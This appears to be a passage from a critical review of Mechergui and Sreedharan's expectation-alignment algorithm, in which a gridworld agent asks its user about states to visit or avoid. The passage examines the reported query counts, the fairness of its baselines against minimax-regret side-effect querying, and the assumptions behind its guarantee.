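The agent can find the conflicts without asking about most of the map. The highest average was 14.25 questions for a grid of 121 squares, or about 12% as many questions as squares. The slowest problems, in the 12×12 Four Rooms, took an average of 225 seconds.

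It is unclear how many problems each average covers. The paper describes five random problems for each size, but five whole numbers cannot average 14.25. Four whole numbers could, and the rounded average of 4.44 is consistent with nine.

The Walkway results are also surprising. If the walkway only added a route, the agent could still take one the user expected, which would satisfy both lists without any questions. The walkway must have changed or blocked some of the routes the user expected, or the user's model must have differed in some other way that the paper does not describe.

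The results do not say how many expectations the algorithm itself broke, which Mechergui and Sreedharan take to be zero because of their proof. A count would have been a useful check that the agent visits the states it is expected to visit, because the paper writes that condition as "frequency ≥ 0", which is true even if the agent never goes there. The program may have used a small positive number instead.

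### How fair the comparisons were

The baseline takes the two lists from Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm, gives a high reward to every state on the visit list and a negative one to every state on the avoid list, and maximises the total. Since most of the listed states don't matter to the user, it can break a real expectation to satisfy several that the user doesn't have. It also leaves out most of inverse reward design, since it neither calculates probabilities for different reward functions nor plans for the worst case.

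The comparison is effectively between the new algorithm with and without its questions. It shows that the questions are necessary in these problems, but not that expectation alignment does better than the 2017 method, let alone a version of that method that queries the user.

The other comparison was with a method for asking about side effects, from *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018). The agent assumes the reward function is correct but doesn't know which features of its surroundings it may change, for example, whether it may dirty a carpet or move a box. It leaves all of them alone unless the user gives permission, and it may ask her only once, about a limited number of features.

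The agent chooses its question by minimax regret, meaning it minimises the most it could lose by not asking a better one. Suppose it can ask about only one carpet, and a route over carpet A is worth 10, a route over carpet B is worth 8, and a route that avoids both is worth 5.

| Question | Worst case | What it gets | What the other question would have given | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I dirty carpet A? | Only B is allowed | 5 | 8 | 3 |
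| May I dirty carpet B? | Only A is allowed | 5 | 10 | 5 |

It asks about carpet A.

To find such questions, the agent first needs the best policy for each combination of features that might be off limits. With ten carpets, there are up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but Zhang and colleagues skip many of them. For example, if the best route with no restrictions crosses only one carpet, forbidding a box elsewhere doesn't change that route, so the agent doesn't need to plan again. In a small example with four relevant features, this rule removed 11 of the 16 combinations. In tests on 6×6 grids with ten carpets, the method found the best question in every case they could check by exhaustive search.

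In Mechergui and Sreedharan's tests, the method solved no problems within 30 minutes. They had marked every feature as unknown, which is the worst case because the method's work can double with each relevant feature. If every square of an 11×11 grid counts as a feature, there are 2¹²¹ combinations, which explains the failure on large grids. The 3×3 maze has only 512 combinations of squares, so the failure there may have more to do with how they translated the maze into features. They do not explain that translation.

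Zhang and colleagues' agent also has a different purpose, which is usually to improve a policy that is already safe, while the agent in these tests has to find an acceptable policy in the first place. Mechergui and Sreedharan did not test the method from *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), which would have been a fairer comparison. Its agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

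### What the guarantee depends on

The algorithm guarantees that any policy it returns meets all the user's expectations, but only if the agent knows her model exactly, its own model is right, and she answers every question correctly. If the agent doesn't know that the user has confused the switches, it will put the safe state on the avoid list and press left without asking.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an expectation that the agent will visit a state requires only a frequency greater than 0. A policy that reaches the safe state one time in a hundred and otherwise stays where it is would meet both of the user's expectations. She could specify a higher frequency in the general notation, but the algorithm handles only "never" and "at least sometimes".

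The most doubtful condition is that the reward function produces what the user wants in her own model. More than half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' study would not have met it. One participant's numbers made endless drinking the best policy. Because the agent never eats under any policy that is optimal for those numbers, the algorithm would put every state in which the agent isn't hungry on the avoid list. The participant had the right model of the grid, so the agent could satisfy both lists immediately, and it would stay at the water without asking anything.

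Mechergui and Sreedharan's definitions allow for a user who misjudges which policy her reward function will produce, and an appendix adapts the algorithm to noisy rationality. The agent then considers every policy that the user has a reasonable chance of expecting. A state goes on the visit list if any of those policies visits it, and on the avoid list if any skips it. Many states will be on both lists, and the agent will have to ask about more states. Mechergui and Sreedharan report no tests of this version. It might still miss the drinking problem, because the participant's mistake was not random. Under those numbers, regular trips to distant food score far below staying at the water, so the agent could judge that the user is too unlikely to expect them and leave them out.
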